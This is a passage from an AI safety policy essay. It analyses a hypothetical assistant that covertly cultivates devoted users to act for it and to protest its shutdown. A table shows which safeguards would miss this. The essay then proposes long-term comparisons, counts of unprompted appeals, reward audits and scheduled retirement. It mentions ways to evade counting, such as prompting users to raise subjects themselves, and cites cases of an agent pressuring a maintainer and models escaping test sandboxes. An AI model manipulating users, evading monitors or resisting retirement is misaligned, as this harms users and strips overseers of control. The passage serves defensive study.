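The aide's memo against the bill is an ordinary part of her job, so her employer would see a policy argument, perhaps a good one. Other targets might write a newspaper column or store a copy of the persona's instructions. Forum moderators, security teams and regulators might each notice one of these actions but would have little reason to connect it to the others. A regulator enforcing China's rules or Article 5 of the EU's AI Act would first have to learn that the assistant was involved.

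When the developer announces the assistant's retirement, its loyal following finally becomes visible as part of a protest. The following's 10,000 members would outnumber the 6,270 accounts that Wu found posting in the campaign for GPT-4o, but many of the other 1.8 million attached users would also protest without the assistant's encouragement. Their distress would be real. Nguyen and colleagues cite research on the closure of a companion app called Soulmate, after which some users reported grief, anxiety and trouble sleeping. Referring distressed users to crisis support would not show how their attachment began.

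| Stage | Safeguards that apply | Likely result | Would the developer notice the following? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training | Sycophancy scores, data screening | Little flattery | No |
| Pre-release tests | Emotional reliance and persuasion tests | Good reliance score, perhaps high persuasiveness | Only if the simulated users include likely targets |
| Single conversations | Break reminders, crisis referrals, attachment ratings | No crisis, some accurate ratings of attachment | No |
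| Patterns across users | Safety summaries, misuse investigations | No violence, self-harm or hostile operator | Only if someone compared what the assistant asked of users |
| Activity off the platform | Moderators, employers, regulators | Mostly lawful acts by sincere people | Rarely, and after the fact |
| Retirement | Notice to users, crisis referrals | Protest and grief | It would see a protest, but not what caused it |

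### Whether safeguards against harmful effects are enough

One reasonable objection to these concerns is that nobody has shown that a deployed system has sought followers for an aim of its own. Both the Spiral Personas and the GPT-4o campaign have simpler explanations, while emotional overreliance is already harming people. A developer with a limited safety budget could reasonably decide to reduce harmful attachment whatever its cause, without having to work out a model's purpose.

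The lack of evidence that AI systems are building loyal followings is some reassurance, but nobody has looked very hard. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested three Anthropic models for a different kind of misconduct, the sabotage of research, and found none. AISI cautioned that its method might miss a sophisticated model that acts only when it is confident of success. An assistant that slowly cultivated devotion in one user in 120,000 would be at least as hard to detect.

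There is also some evidence that models can manipulate people without being told to. AISI's *Incident Report*, published in August 2026, describes an agent that invented online identities during a cyber test and used them to pressure a software maintainer to approve malicious code. The maintainer refused, and AISI sees no clear sign of similar activity outside testing. The agent was trying to complete its assigned task, not recruiting people for an aim of its own.

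Asking a model about its conduct may not reveal much either. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) recreated that test in simulation. Anthropic's Mythos 5 often attacked even in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people.

The objection is right that safeguards should focus on effects, but the current ones measure too few of them. They check for distress, withdrawal from other people and poor judgment, and the aide shows none of these. The harm falls on people who would have been safer if regulators could withdraw a dangerous model. A developer could measure this kind of effect by counting how often a model leads users to act on its behalf, without first deciding whether the model has an aim. The count would also include cases where role-play got out of control or a company used its chatbot to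 gather political support.

The cause still matters once the developer has found a problem. If a reward signal produced the behaviour, changing the signal and retraining may be enough. If the model has an aim of its own, the developer also has to doubt the model's results in other tests and any work it has done on its successors.

### Comparing versions over months

A/B tests usually end when the developer has chosen a version. A developer could instead keep a random group of users on the old version for several months and compare them with users of the new one. The comparison would cover how many people become attached, whether they still mention friends, and what each version asks them to do.

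Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that OpenAI had never studied its users' emotional attachment before it worked with MIT on a month-long trial of 981 people. On average, the participants who used ChatGPT the most had the worst mental and social outcomes. Loneliness may have caused some of the heavy use, but the result is a good reason not to count extra use as a success.

That trial would be too small to detect selective cultivation. Even with 2,000 participants, it would have less than a 2% chance of including one of the hypothetical assistant's targets. Giving the new version to 1% of all users would include about 100 targets, along with 18,000 attached users. Only a developer has access to that many people, so an outside auditor would have to work with the developer's data.

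Such a comparison would also have to run for months, because the assistant waited eight months before it mentioned the bill. Replacing models often would cut the comparison short, but it would also make it harder for a model to build a loyal following, unless the next model had the same aim and inherited its memories of users.

### Counting similar appeals to many users

The most useful addition would probably be to count regularly how often a model appeals to users to act on its behalf without being prompted. The count would need to include hints, since the assistant never asked the aide for anything.

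A count across all users can reveal a problem before anyone knows which users are involved. Suppose the old version made such an appeal to one attached user in 1,000 each month, or 1,800 people, mostly during emotional role-play. If the new version did the same and also appealed to 3,000 of its targets, the count would rise to about 4,800. Chance alone would rarely change the count by more than about 130. The increase might still have an innocent cause, such as a popular new role-play prompt, so investigators would need to read a sample of the conversations.

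Anthropic has already run a search on this scale, but on test transcripts rather than users' conversations. After Claude models reached the open internet during cyber evaluations, Anthropic scanned the records for signs of internet access and had Claude review the 9.2 million transcripts flagged. Anthropic found the four incidents it already knew about and no others as serious. Hints are much harder to search for than web addresses, so the first scan for appeals would have to be broader and would miss more.

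The developer could run another company's open model on its own machines as the judge, so that no conversations left its systems. A very careful system could still avoid the count by leading users to raise the subject themselves.

### Auditing the reward signals

OpenAI says that each reward signal "has its quirks". An audit would look for signals that reward a model for treating some users differently, starting by breaking down any gain in approval by type of user. Suppose approval rose by 60 percentage points among the 10,000 users the assistant was targeting and stayed the same elsewhere. The average for all users would rise by 0.0005 points, too little to notice. Among attached users it would rise by about 0.3 points, and among attached users with influential jobs by much more.

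The auditor would then retrain the model without each signal in turn to see whether the behaviour disappeared. This might not be enough, since OpenAI blamed a combination of changes for its model's flattery in April 2025. With five signals, testing the removal of each one and each pair would take 15 training runs. A developer could do most of them on smaller models, though these might behave differently.

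An audit like this works best when the cause is commercial or accidental. If the assistant aimed to build a loyal following but earned no extra reward for doing so, the auditor could find nothing wrong with the signals and miss the aim. The developer should not treat a clean audit as proof that the model has no such aim.

### Planning the retirement

A retirement date set at release would help even if all detection failed. To keep the assistant running, its followers would have to overturn a rule that applies to every model, which is harder than persuading a company to reverse one unpopular decision. Users would also know from the start that the relationship would end. Nguyen and colleagues suggest reminding distressed users that a companion's memory, behaviour or personality may change, and a known date would make that reminder more concrete.

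The developer could also check whether the model's unprompted appeals rose once it had information about its retirement and, if so, who received them. A rise mainly among journalists, engineers and legislators' aides would be hard to explain as an imitation of sad stories in the training data.

Scheduled retirement has weaknesses too. A developer can postpone the date if the model is making money, and followers can lobby for an exception or copy the persona's instructions into another company's model. Publishing the date and requiring an outside body to approve any extension would make postponement harder. The developer should also practise switching to a replacement at short notice while the model is still harmless, in case it needs to be withdrawn in an emergency.
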